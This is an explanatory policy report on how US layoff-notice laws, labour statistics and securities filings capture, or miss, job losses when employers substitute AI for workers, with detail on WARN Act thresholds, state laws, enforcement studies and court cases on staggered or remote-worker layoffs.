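# Can regulators see AI-driven workforce substitution under current disclosure rules?

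## How AI can replace workers without a layoff

AI substitution occurs when an AI system does work that people once did, so the employer needs fewer people or fewer hours for it. Economists treat it as a case of displacement, in which machines take over human tasks. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) contrasts displacement with reinstatement, the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. Both matter to governments, which pay unemployment benefits, fund retraining and answer for the state of the labor market. In the United States, governments rely on layoff notices, company filings, payroll reports, and surveys of employers and households, most of which predate generative AI. A few states, including New York and California, have begun to ask employers about AI directly.

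An employer can substitute AI for people without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, the company's own AI model. According to Neely's summary of the findings in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because a position was eliminated. Anthropic chose the companies for variety, and all of them are its customers, so the proportions do not carry over to the whole economy. The pattern still fits poorly with a disclosure system that Congress and the states built around layoffs.

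### What counts as AI substitution

Esposito and Zhang point out that a lawyer or analyst can keep the same title while their work changes substantially. If AI drafts the contracts and the firm gives the lawyer other things to do, AI has replaced some hours of human work without changing employment.

Gupta and Kumar (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* that AI agents, which receive a goal and carry out all the steps themselves, make redeployment less likely. They give the hypothetical example of a bookkeeping agent that closes the monthly accounts at 80 percent of a human's quality, with one reviewer catching the errors of fifty such agents. An employer in that position has more reason to drop the role than to redeploy the bookkeepers. Their own data give this argument little support so far. Their measure of AI exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work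 AI could do, had practically no correlation with job changes between 2023 and 2024 (−0.04 across 296 pairs of occupation and region). A high exposure score therefore can't be used as a count of lost jobs.

Some employers cut jobs to pay for AI. Oracle laid off 30,000 people in March 2026, roughly 18 percent of its global workforce, to fund AI infrastructure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on AI and layoffs. Oracle made those cuts to free up money, whether or not any AI system could do the work. Jack Dorsey said the payments company Block cut 40 percent of its staff because AI tools and smaller teams had changed what it takes to run a business. If his account is accurate, Block's cuts were substitution. Reuters reported that Meta planned cuts both to offset spending on AI infrastructure and to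 prepare for more efficient, AI-assisted staff.

Other employers blame AI for cuts they made for unrelated reasons, a practice known as AI-washing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, first promoted AI as a way to shrink the workforce and later called the company's cuts "not really AI-driven", as Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* recounts.

Whether an employer has replaced workers with AI depends on who or what does their work afterwards. If an AI system does it, the employer has substituted AI for people. If colleagues absorb it by working harder, or nobody does it, the employer has cut jobs for another reason, even if it publicly blames AI. Cases where colleagues use AI to absorb the work are harder to classify and probably common.

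### Who keeps the records

State labor departments get the most direct information about job losses. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, an employer must notify the state, the workers and local officials 60 days before a large layoff or closure. The notice is meant to give workers, their families and their communities time to adjust and look for other jobs, according to the federal regulations in eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification*. States also run unemployment insurance, for which employers report each worker's pay every quarter. To send help and pay benefits, a state needs names, places and dates, but it doesn't need to know why the jobs were lost.

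The US Department of Labor wrote the WARN regulations and funds much of the retraining, but employers do not send it the notices. Its Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month through the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). The bureau asks each employer for its number of employees, openings, hires, quits, layoffs and other separations, but not for the reasons. It also publishes the unemployment rate from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of households.

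The Census Bureau conducts the CPS interviews and also runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which tracks business conditions and asks firms whether they use AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a narrower focus because it protects investors. Listed companies must report their total headcount once a year and disclose material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The closure of a call center may not meet that test, even if it matters a great deal to the town.

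States know which employers cut jobs but have had little reason to ask why. The statistical agencies could ask, but they promise respondents confidentiality and publish only totals, so regulators cannot use their surveys to identify particular employers.

### Seven routes from AI to fewer jobs

A mass layoff is the most visible way to replace workers with AI. An insurer that installs an AI system and dismisses 200 of the 300 claims handlers in one office has to file a layoff notice. The dismissed workers also drop out of its wage records, and JOLTS counts them as layoffs.

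Small layoffs hurt the workers just as much as large ones but leave fewer records. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains that federal law generally requires notice only when at least 50 people lose their jobs at a single site, and that losses at an employer's different sites are not combined. An employer that dismisses 20 people at each of ten offices owes no federal notice, though JOLTS and the wage records still capture the departures.

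Employers can replace workers with AI through attrition, by leaving posts empty when people resign or retire and having AI take over their work. According to Neely, about a third of the reductions in Anthropic's interviews happened this way. Layoff notices don't cover these reductions, because the statute, reproduced on OpenJurist, excludes voluntary departures and retirements from its definition of "employment loss". JOLTS records a quit and the worker drops out of the wage records, but neither source shows that the employer chose to leave the post empty.

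Employers can also stop hiring for an occupation (hiring cessation, if they stop for good), hire more slowly, or grow without adding the posts they would otherwise have needed. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the clearest case. It studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used the software platform GitHub when GitHub launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for businesses in January 2023. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of the timing of a contract review, technical hiring fell by 29 percent after a year, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39, and hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent. Separations did not rise. The average firm employed 8,000 people, so the missing hires came to less than 0.2 percent of its workforce each quarter, too few to show up in its headcount within the year. Such a change could appear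 in public records only as fewer openings and hires in JOLTS, fewer new names in the wage records and, perhaps, more young people without work in the CPS.

What employers must report depends on whether a law covers slower hiring or only a complete stop. The June 2026 draft of California's SB 951 defined a "technological cessation in hiring" as a permanent end to hiring for an occupation or position, and excluded an overall reduction in positions. One company in the Anthropic interviews cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents against the company's approval rules. Under the draft's definition, the company would probably have had nothing to report if it still planned to hire a few reviewers.

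Even a ban on dismissals would not stop employers from replacing workers with AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market that starts with 250 positions and adds AI workers at 70 percent of the human wage. Human employment fell by 12.2 workers. With dismissals banned, it still fell by 5.0, because AI took openings that people would have filled. Layoffs accounted for the other 7.2, so the simulation gives no reason to expect employers to keep sparing existing staff once AI is much cheaper than they are.

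Employers can cut hours without changing the number of employees. The WARN Act counts a cut in hours as an employment loss only if it exceeds 50 percent in every month of a six-month period, so an employer that moves its staff from 40 hours a week to 25 does not have to give notice. JOLTS counts full-time and part-time employees alike and would show no change. The CPS could pick up the lost hours because it asks people how long they worked, and the wage records would show lower pay.

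Companies can drop contractors more easily than employees. In January 2024 the language-learning company Duolingo chose not to renew about 10 percent of its contractors, and a spokesperson attributed part of the decision to AI, as Fortune (2024) reported. No full-time employee lost a job, and the company denied that this was a "straight replacement" of workers with AI. Independent contractors are not on a payroll, so JOLTS and the wage records do not cover them, and the federal notice rules protect only employees. The CPS might record that a self-employed person has less work. The Census Bureau's annual data on businesses without employees, which Esposito and Zhang put at 30.4 million for 2023, could show lower receipts, but only after a delay and without identifying the lost client.

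A company can also take work from an outside supplier and give it to an AI system. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that nine of the 58 companies in Anthropic's study had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer support and legal services. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that offshore contractors were affected most. The job losses then occur at the supplier. If the supplier is American and large enough, its layoff notice, payroll and survey returns will show them but won't connect them to the client's AI system. If the supplier is in India or the Philippines, no US employment record will show them.

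### Job loss, AI use and the link between them

Suppose a state official learns that a company has cut its support staff by a third and that it runs an AI chatbot. Those two facts do not establish that the chatbot caused the cuts.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that heavier AI use went with weaker employment across 364 cognitive occupations between 2022 and 2025. But AI use can also rise because employment has fallen, as when a short-staffed team turns to AI after colleagues leave, and a fall in demand can both reduce employment and increase AI use. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a survey of managers, 41.9 percent of firms with sustained revenue declines expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, against 28.5 percent of other firms. A struggling firm may have more reason to automate, but it may also find AI the most comfortable explanation for not hiring people it could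 not afford anyway. National job totals are hard to attribute to AI for similar reasons. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, but the researchers who produced the estimate also point to interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring.

Raymond and Dillon had to work around this problem to measure Copilot's effect on hiring. Monthly hiring rates at firms that never adopted Copilot fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed a general slump to AI. Early adopters had been hiring more than other firms before Copilot arrived, so comparing adopters with the rest could have hidden a real effect. The researchers instead used the dates of each firm's regular contract review with GitHub,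 which the parties had fixed before Copilot existed. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. The researchers could then estimate Copilot's effect by dividing the difference in hiring between the two groups by the difference in adoption. This required GitHub's licensing records, which no public agency holds. The result is an average over many firms, so an official could not use it to determine whether a particular applicant missed out on a job because of AI.

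The alternative is attribution, a statement that AI caused a particular job loss, which in practice the employer makes. This still leaves a difficulty that Esposito and Zhang note: counting displaced hours requires a counterfactual, an estimate of the work people would otherwise have done. An employer has better information for that estimate than a regulator does, but also more reason to skew it.

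BTOS is the main public source on AI use. For the job losses themselves, what the records can register depends on the route:

| Route | Layoff notice | JOLTS | Wage records | CPS | Securities filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass layoff | Yes | Layoffs | Names drop out | Unemployed people | If material |
| Small layoffs | No | Layoffs | Names drop out | Unemployed people | Rarely |
| Leavers not replaced | No | Quits | Names drop out | Little or nothing | Yearly headcount |
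| Hiring stopped or slowed | No federal notice | Fewer openings and hires | Fewer new names | Entrants without work | Yearly headcount, if it falls |
| Shorter hours | Only cuts of more than half for six months | No | Lower pay | Hours worked | Rarely |
| Fewer independent contractors | No | No | No | Less self-employment | Rarely |
| Work withdrawn from a US supplier | Supplier's notice, if large enough | Supplier's layoffs and hires | Supplier's payroll | Supplier's former staff | Supplier's filing, if listed |
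| Work withdrawn from a foreign supplier | No | No | No | No | Rarely |

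## What layoff-notice laws record

A layoff notice names the employer and, unlike wage records, reaches the state before the jobs end. But employers have to send one only when they cut enough jobs at one site within a set period. The federal threshold dates from 1988 and does not refer to technology.

### Which job cuts require a federal notice

The federal *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* applies to businesses that have at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers, or at least 100 employees of any kind who together work 4,000 or more hours a week, not counting overtime. The law counts as part-time anyone who averages fewer than 20 hours a week, as well as full-time staff who have worked for the employer for fewer than six of the previous 12 months. *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), a review by the Government Accountability Office, found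 that employers of this size made up less than 2 percent of all employers but had 64 percent of the workforce. Ordinary government bodies are exempt, so a county that replaces its records clerks with an AI system owes no federal notice.

A covered employer must give notice of a "plant closing" or a "mass layoff," in offices as well as factories. A plant closing is the shutdown of a whole site, or of a facility or "operating unit" within it, in which at least 50 full-time employees lose their jobs within 30 days. A mass layoff is any other cut at a single site in which, within 30 days, at least 500 full-time employees lose their jobs, or at least 50 do and they make up at least 33 percent of the site's full-time staff. GAO calls the percentage test the one-third rule. Smaller cuts at the same site can together require notice if they fall within 90 days of each other.

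Because of the one-third rule, the reporting threshold rises with the size of the site. An employer must give notice if it dismisses at least 50 people at a site with 150 full-time employees, 198 at a site with 600, or 396 at a site with 1,200. At sites with more than about 1,500 employees, the threshold is a flat 500.

The regulations in eCFR, which the Labor Department issued in 1989, define what counts as one site. A campus or a group of neighboring buildings usually counts as one, while two plants on opposite sides of a town are separate sites if they employ different workers. Salespeople and others who work away from the employer's premises belong to the site that serves as their home base. The same rule presumably covers staff who work from home, though the regulations do not mention them.

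Some workers who lose their positions have not suffered an "employment loss" under the Act. They include workers who turn down a transfer within commuting distance when their employer consolidates two offices, and workers whom the employer moves into its own retraining program, provided the move is not a disguised dismissal. An employer that automates a department and retrains everyone in it therefore owes no notice. This fits the Act's purpose of preparing people for unemployment, but it leaves no record of the automation.

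### What the employer has to tell the state

The 60 days' notice goes to the workers' union, or to each affected worker if there is no union. It also goes to the state unit that helps dislocated workers and to the chief elected official of the local government.

In its full form, the notice to the state and the local official gives:

- the address of the site and a company contact;
- whether the cuts are permanent or temporary, and whether the whole plant will close;
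- the date of the first separation and the schedule for the rest;
- the job titles affected and the number of people in each;
- whether senior staff may displace junior ones ("bumping rights"), and the details of any union.

Employers can choose a shorter version containing only the site, the contact, the first date and the number of people affected. They must then keep the rest on site for officials who ask for it. A state that receives the short version learns the job titles only if it follows up, and they are the best clue in the notice to whether AI could have taken over the work. Neither version includes the site's total employment, so officials can't calculate from a notice what share of the staff is leaving.

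The Act does not require employers to give a reason for layoffs. They must explain only the timing, and only if they postpone a layoff or give less than 60 days' notice. The Act allows shorter notice because of a natural disaster, because of business circumstances the employer could not reasonably foresee, or when a "faltering company" is seeking money or business to keep a site open. An employer would struggle to describe its own purchase of an AI system as unforeseeable. A supplier that loses the employer's business to that system might have a better case, because the regulations list a main client's sudden cancellation of a major contract as an example of unforeseeable circumstances. A call-center firm whose largest client replaced it with a chatbot could give short notice and cite the lost contract without mentioning the chatbot.

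Stricter enforcement of the existing content rules would not reveal the reasons for layoffs either. GAO estimated that about 90 percent of notices from 2001 contained every element it checked for, based on a random national sample of 600 notices, of which 555 were usable. New York has since added a question about automation to its form, and California's 2026 amendment deals with AI.

### Stricter thresholds in the states

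Several states have passed their own versions of the Act. New York's covers employers with 50 or more full-time employees. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, a layoff requires notice if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up 33 percent of the site, or at least 250 regardless of their share. Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 860-A* also requires notice when closing a site or an operating unit eliminates the jobs of at least 25 people. New York State Senate's *Section 860-B* (2021) requires employers to notify workers, the state labor department and local workforce boards 90 days ahead. New York keeps the federal exclusion of resignations and retirements, so employers there can also shrink by attrition without notifying anyone.

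Before the amendment, California required an employer with 75 or more full- and part-time employees to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California has no percentage test. The employer also had to give notice before relocating or closing a covered establishment. The contents of the notice followed the federal list.

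| | Federal | New York | California before the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer size | 100 full-time employees | 50 full-time employees | 75 full- and part-time employees |
| Layoffs within 30 days | 50 people if 33% of the site, or 500 | 25 people if 33% of the site, or 250 | 50 people |
| Closing of a site | 50 people | 25 people | Any covered establishment |
| Length of notice | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days |
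| Smallest layoff that requires notice at a site of 1,200 | 396 people | 250 people | 50 people |

*A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) reports that Iowa and Vermont have also dropped the one-third rule and that their laws cover employers with as few as 25 or 50 employees. New Jersey lengthened its notice period from 60 to 90 days in 2023.

### Dismissing 300 people out of 1,200

Suppose a company employs 1,200 people at one site, all full-time and with more than six months' service. It installs AI systems that take over much of the routine work and dismisses 300 people on the same day. The company is large enough for the federal Act to apply, but a layoff of fewer than 500 people counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least 50 people and at least 33 percent of the site's workforce, which here is 396 people. The company therefore owes no federal notice of a mass layoff.

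New York requires 90 days' notice for the same layoff because it exceeds 250 people, and California requires 60 days because it exceeds 50. In a state without its own notice law, the company could dismiss all 300 people immediately without informing any public official.

The federal answer could change if the 300 make up a whole department, such as claims processing. The regulations define an operating unit as a distinct product, operation or "specific work function", and they treat a unit as shut down once its work has effectively ceased, even if a few employees remain. Under those rules, the company would owe notice of a plant closing. It could reply that the work has not ceased, because the AI system still processes claims. The regulations give no example of a unit whose work continues without its staff, so the company's duty could depend on how a court read them. If the company instead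 cuts the 300 from across its departments, no unit has closed.

Whether the company owes notice also depends on how many of its workers are part-timers or recent hires, who do not count toward the total. If another 300 of the 1,200 were in those groups and the company kept all of them, the 300 it dismissed would be 33.3 percent of the 900 who count, and it would owe notice. Someone who knew only that the company had dismissed 300 of its 1,200 workers could not tell whether it owed notice.

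*Dislocated Workers* (Morra, 1993), testimony to a Senate subcommittee on an earlier GAO review, described a manufacturer that laid off 475 of its 1,700 workers, or 28 percent, and did not have to give notice.

### Enforcement by lawsuit

No federal or state agency enforces the federal Act. The Labor Department has no legal standing in lawsuits under it, so it does not issue opinions on whether a particular employer should have given notice. Workers, their unions and local governments can sue in federal court, but the court cannot stop the layoff.

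A worker who wins a suit over missing notice receives back pay and benefits for each day of missing notice, up to 60 days or half the number of days they worked for the employer, whichever is less. As of GAO's 2003 review of the case law, the Third Circuit appeals court awarded pay for all 60 calendar days, while the other circuits that had ruled on the point counted only the working days in that period, about 42. For someone earning $200 a day, the two methods yield $12,000 and $8,400.

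An employer that fails to notify the local government also risks a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, but it avoids the penalty if it pays workers what they are owed within three weeks. The Act sets no penalty for failing to notify the state. An employer prepared to pay 60 days' wages can therefore leave the state uninformed at no further cost. Representatives of both employers and employees told GAO that some companies do roughly this. Some offer pay instead of notice, and others ask workers to sign away their rights under the Act, sometimes in return for severance. The workers may be no worse off financially, but the state gets no advance notice of the layoffs.

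GAO knew of only 66 lawsuits by December 1992, nearly four years after the Act took effect. Morra reported that workers balked at the cost of a lawyer when the most they could win was 60 days' pay, and that local officials feared being seen as hostile to business. Lawyers were wary of taking cases because they could not find out enough about a layoff to judge whether the employer had broken the law. GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the Labor Department the power to enforce the Act.

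California's law had much the same remedies before it was amended, with back pay for up to 60 days, a penalty of up to $500 a day, and lawsuits by workers, unions and local governments.

### How many layoffs produce a notice

Both times GAO measured the Act's reach, it used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Mass Layoff Statistics. That program identified workplaces where at least 50 people had filed new claims for unemployment benefits within five weeks. State officials then telephoned the employer to ask how many workers it had let go, why, and for how long. The bureau had promised employers confidentiality, so GAO could not contact them and could establish only which events appeared to meet the legal tests.

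The earlier review covered 11 states in 1990. Morra reported 1,412 layoffs of 50 or more workers. GAO set aside 762 because the work was seasonal, the employer had fewer than 100 workers, or its workforce size was unknown. The Act did not cover 415 (64 percent) of the remaining 650, 317 of them because of the one-third rule.

In the second review, which covered the whole country in 2001, GAO found that 24 percent of 8,350 layoffs and closures appeared to require notice. The Act applied to 82 percent of the 1,253 closures but only 13 percent of the 7,097 layoffs. The one-third rule alone excluded 3,210 layoffs affecting about 415,000 workers. A company that substitutes AI for part of its staff usually keeps the site open, so the layoff figure better indicates how often AI substitution would produce a notice. Even 13 percent is an overestimate, because the bureau's program left out cuts that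 produced fewer than 50 benefit claims.

Many employers that appeared to owe a notice did not file one. In the 1990 data, GAO found no notice on file with the state for 54 percent of 149 closures that seemed to meet the criteria. For 2001, the bureau matched notices to 717 of the 1,974 events that appeared to require them, or 36 percent. It found matches for 46 percent of the closures and 26 percent of the layoffs.

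These compliance figures are less certain than they look, because the bureau matched notices to events by employer name and state and may have missed notices filed under a subsidiary's name. States received 5,349 notices for 2001, far more than the number of events that seemed to require one. GAO took the surplus as a sign that employers were following the Act's advice to give notice even when they didn't have to, but some of the surplus may be notices that the matching missed. The finding on how the one-third rule affects coverage is more reliable because it does not depend on the matching.

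GAO reviewed 68 reported court decisions from 1998 to 2002 and found that the Act's thresholds were the most common subject of litigation. Lawyers told GAO that some employers could not work out whether the Act applied to them, and that others were skilled at arranging the numbers to avoid it.

### Whether the laws gave workers more warning

In 1994, Addison and Blackburn studied layoff notice using workers' reports in the Displaced Worker Survey, a CPS supplement for people who have recently lost jobs. They found no rise in the share of displaced workers who had received at least 30 days' written notice during the Act's first three years, 1989 to 1991. They suggested several possible reasons, including that employers did not know about the Act or arranged layoffs to avoid it, but found no strong evidence for any of them.

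In *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski (2024) argue that the earlier data stopped too early. They extended the same survey data to 2022, covering about 45,000 displaced workers, and found that the share with 30 days' written notice rose from about 9 percent in 1990–1991 to about 20 percent in 1992–1993, then stayed near that level. They credit the Act because the increase appeared in every region at about the same time, as a federal law would be expected to cause, but another nationwide change in those years could have produced the same pattern. They think the increase was delayed by two years because employers were slow to learn about the Act and to believe that anyone would enforce it; lawsuits began to increase in 1991.

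The evidence on the effects of state laws is mixed. Fallick and colleagues saw no clear increase in notice in three large states after those states widened their coverage, although the margins of error for single states were large. But when New York raised its required notice from 60 to 90 days in February 2009, the median length of notice there rose from close to 60 days to close to 90, while it did not change in Illinois, which kept its 60-day requirement.

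Malik and Rabier used the same survey to study seven states that adopted notice laws between 2003 and 2019. They compared 17,086 displaced workers in those states and in states without such laws, before and after adoption. The laws raised the share of workers with at least 30 days' notice by about 4 percentage points, and by 6.8 points in states whose laws covered employers with fewer than 75 employees. An effect of 4 points is small enough to be missed in the state-by-state graphs that Fallick and colleagues examined. Malik and Rabier also excluded most workers whom the state laws could not have covered, by counting only plant closings in states that kept the one-third rule. This exclusion made an effect easier to find, so the 4-point estimate does not apply to all displaced workers.

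They also estimated that at least 30 days' notice made workers 4 to 7 percentage points less likely to go through a spell without work after losing their jobs. This estimate calls for some caution because the result depends on the method. A standard method, which used the timing of the state laws to isolate the effect of notice, gave reductions of more than 70 points, which the researchers considered implausible. The smaller estimates come from a second method, designed for cases where a law changes the experience of only some workers. Those estimates are close to the difference between workers with and without notice after adjusting for age, pay, occupation and similar factors. The reduction was largest for people with no education beyond high school.

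### What officials gain from a notice

Layoff notices work reasonably well for the workers and places they cover. State staff can visit a site and explain retraining and job services while the workers are still there. In GAO's survey for the 1993 review, 47 percent of the 251 employers that responded believed that notice had helped their workers find new jobs sooner. Most employers spent less than $500 preparing the notice, though 29 percent reported lower productivity afterwards. Some states also send help when employers file notices that the law did not require.

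Notices often give less than the 60 days' warning the law generally requires. GAO estimated that 68 percent of the notices for 2001 were dated at least 60 days before the layoff, and that the average was 49 days. In the 1990 sample, states received 54 percent of notices less than 60 days ahead, and 20 of the 397 arrived after the layoff or closure.

Researchers also use notices to follow the labor market as a whole. Krolikowski and Lunsford collected workplace-level notices from the states and have published the number of workers affected. *WARNing*, by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, finds that notices can come up to five months before official labor market reports, but notes that many employers file on the day of the layoff. Trends in notices can be informative even when most layoffs never produce one, as long as the share that do stays fairly steady. AI could change that share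 if employers come to cut staff mainly through partial layoffs at sites that stay open, and notices could then stay flat while job losses rise.

No federal agency receives the notices, so there is no national file to search, according to the Congressional Research Service. To build its sample for 2001, GAO had to ask all 50 states and the District of Columbia for their lists. When it requested copies of 600 notices, the states could not produce 40. They had lost or destroyed some. In other cases, the employer had never filed a notice, and officials had learned of the layoff elsewhere, such as from a newspaper.

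## How job cuts stay below the reporting thresholds

An employer that cuts jobs without filing a layoff notice may have broken the law, as many employers in GAO's reviews appear to have done. It may instead have deliberately arranged the cuts so that it owed no notice, or made cuts the law does not cover without considering the thresholds. The state's files look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better enforcement would catch employers that ignore the law, a tighter rule against evasion might catch those that plan around it, and only a broader law would cover the rest.

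An employer deliberately avoids notice when it chooses the size, timing or form of its cuts because of the notice rules. An employer that leaves posts empty to save on severance pay is not deliberately avoiding notice, though the state learns just as little.

### The 90-day rule

The WARN Act has a rule against splitting one layoff into several small ones. The regulations in eCFR require employers to look ahead and back 30 days, and then 90 days. Within any 30 days, an employer counts every job loss at the site, whatever the cause. Over 90 days, it adds together groups of job losses that were each too small to require notice. If the total reaches the threshold, the workers in every group are entitled to 60 days' notice, unless the employer can show that the groups resulted from "separate and distinct actions and causes" and that it was not trying to evade the Act.

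The Department of Labor's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)* (1989), which explains the regulations, gives the example of a company with 180 employees that dismisses 30, 29, 6 and 5 people within 90 days. No group reaches 50, but they total 70 people, or 39 percent of the workforce, and the company owes notice to all of them. The department declined to define "separate and distinct" because it considered the words clear enough, so courts have had to apply them case by case.

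Employers have had mixed success with this defense. Financial Fusion, a subsidiary of the software company Sybase, conceded that it had dismissed 56 people within 90 days in 2001. It blamed its finances for the September layoffs and a restructuring by its parent for the October ones, according to Quimbee's *Allen v. Sybase, Inc*. The trial court rejected the argument. According to FindLaw's *Allen v. Sybase, Inc* (2006), an appeals court later reversed part of the judgment on the separate question of whether the workers who sued could have expected to lose their jobs in the mass layoff.

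RMI Titanium won in the Sixth Circuit's *OCAW, Local 7-629, et al. v. RMI Titanium Co* (2000). The company had 269 workers at its plant when the disputed layoffs began in 1991, and both sides agreed that 87 of them, or 32.34 percent, lost their jobs within 90 days. Two more would have taken the total past the 33 percent threshold. The union wanted to count three employees on a research project, but the company said it had let them go because an Italian partner had stopped paying its share of the costs. The union also wanted to count 27 people who had returned temporarily to cover for senior colleagues on voluntary leave. The majority excluded both groups, so the company owed no notice. A dissenting judge would have sent the case to trial.

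An employer that introduces one AI system department by department over three months would probably struggle to show that each round of dismissals had a separate cause. This would be easier if it attributed one round to automation and the next to weak sales. The rule therefore gives employers a reason to vary their explanations, which makes those explanations less useful as evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

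### Two rounds of 40 dismissals

Suppose an employer has 150 full-time employees at one site and replaces 80 of them with AI systems, 40 at a time. Each round falls short of the federal minimum of 50 people, so whether the employer must give notice depends on the time between the rounds.

| Both rounds fall within | Federal notice |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Required for all 80, whatever the causes |
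| 90 days, but not 30 | Required for all 80, unless the employer shows separate causes and no attempt to evade |
| More than 90 days | Not required |

If the employer dismisses the first 40 on March 2 and the rest on May 1, all 80 should have had notice, the first group by January 1. The employer would have to plan both rounds by then or risk owing back pay. If it moves the second round to June 15, it owes no one federal notice, even though the site has lost more than half its staff in 105 days.

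State law might still apply. By June the site has 110 employees, so the second round removes 36 percent of them, which exceeds New York's threshold of 25 people and 33 percent. The employer would owe state notice for that round if New York, like the federal government, measures the workforce on the date notice is due. Neither round reaches California's threshold of 50.

Whether an employer must count two rounds of job cuts together can depend on when the second group's jobs legally end. According to Justia's summary of *Morton v. Vanderbilt Univ* (2016), Vanderbilt University dismissed 194 people on July 1, 2013, too few to count as a mass layoff. On September 17, 78 days later, it told a second group that their jobs would end on November 16, 138 days after the first dismissals, and sent them home on full pay. The Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the second group lost their jobs only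 in November, so the university did not have to add the two groups together.

JD Supra's *WARN Act Does Not Prohibit Employers From Spacing Layoffs* concludes from the ruling that employers may schedule layoffs to avoid the notice requirements, and advises them to plan staggered cuts well in advance. On that reading, an attempt to evade the Act counts against an employer only if the rounds fall within 90 days, so an employer may lawfully wait longer to avoid giving notice. The ruling did not depend on whether Vanderbilt had done so.

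Courts have been less tolerant when early dismissals are part of a closure the employer has already announced. According to Justia, a mine operator told more than 300 employees on October 2, 1995 that 89 of them would lose their jobs the next day and the rest when the mine closed in December. The company argued that it owed notice only to people laid off within 30 days of the closing. The trial court disagreed and awarded damages to the 89.

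### Losing 300 jobs through turnover

Employers that cut jobs through attrition don't need to schedule layoffs to stay below the thresholds. At a site of 1,200 people, dismissing 300 on one day would require a notice in New York or California. Suppose instead that a fifth of the staff leave in an ordinary year and the employer stops replacing them as AI systems take over their work. After 12 months, 240 people have left and 960 remain. At the same rate, another 60 leave over the next three and a half months. The site has lost 300 jobs in a little over 15 months, and the employer owes no notice under federal, New York or California law because it has not laid anyone off.

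In practice the decline might take longer. New recruits tend to leave sooner than long-serving staff, so turnover usually falls once hiring stops. People will also leave posts that AI cannot fill, and the employer will have to move colleagues into them. An employer that manages this well avoids dismissing 300 people, which is one reason to be careful about calling it evasion.

Attrition also changes the thresholds for later layoffs. The Department of Labor measures the workforce on the date when notice is due, and it allows a more typical figure only in unusual cases, which do not include ordinary attrition. Once the site has shrunk to 900 people, the employer must give notice if it dismisses 297 at once, down from 396. But attrition can also take a small company outside the Act, for example if it shrinks from 110 employees to 99 before it closes.

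### Staff who work from home

Courts disagree over whether the home-base rule for salespeople and similar staff also covers people who work at home. If it does not, each home is in effect a separate site with one employee, and an employer could replace hundreds of home-based call-center agents with AI without reaching 50 job losses at any site.

Xtend Healthcare ran a virtual call center whose staff worked from home in several states under managers at its Tennessee headquarters. After the company cut jobs in early 2022, a former supervisor sued, and a federal court in Tennessee dismissed his federal claim in March 2026. According to the law firm McDermott's *WARN Act risks for remote workforces after Dargon* (2026), the court held that the rule for counting off-site workers toward a company site covers only those whose duties involve travel. Four weeks later, the Tennessee Department of Labor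 and Workforce Development told employers in *Do remote employees count toward WARN thresholds?* (2026) that remote staff generally do count, at the site they report to or receive assignments from.

In *Smith v. Zulily, LLC* (2025), another federal court, the Western District of Washington, was more receptive to remote workers. Zulily, an online retailer, dismissed its entire staff in late 2023. According to the complaint, it gave 60 days' notice, or pay instead, only to people who worked in person at its headquarters and warehouses. Four employees who worked mostly from home sued, and Zulily argued that none of them had worked at a site with 50 people. The judge refused to dismiss the case. By giving notice to the in-person staff, Zulily had accepted that its headquarters and warehouses were large enough to count, and the judge thought the home-based staff might qualify as workers affected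 by their closing. She left that question for a later stage of the case.

McDermott's lawyers note that, since the pandemic, no federal appeals court has settled how to count remote workers. New York's rules for its own law have counted remote workers based at a site since June 2023, according to Employment Law Worldview. Elsewhere, an employer that replaces a remote team might conclude in good faith that it owes no notice, and a court might later disagree.

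### Buyouts, poor performance and return-to-office orders

People who accept a buyout or early retirement leave voluntarily, so they do not count toward the threshold. The Department of Labor gives the example of an employer that plans to close a unit of 55 people. If six of them take early retirement, the employer dismisses only 49 and probably owes no notice. The department still advised giving notice, because employers must decide at least 60 days ahead, before they know how many people will accept. An employer that guesses wrong could owe at least 50 workers 60 days' pay, far more than the cost of sending 55 letters.

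An employer can avoid the guesswork by offering the buyouts first. A company that dismisses 420 of the 1,200 people at a site, or 35 percent, has to give notice. If 40 of the 420 take buyouts beforehand, the other 380 dismissals are 32.8 percent of the remaining 1,160 people, and the company owes no federal notice. The departures must be voluntary. A resignation obtained by undue pressure, or by making the job intolerable, is a "constructive discharge" and counts as a job loss.

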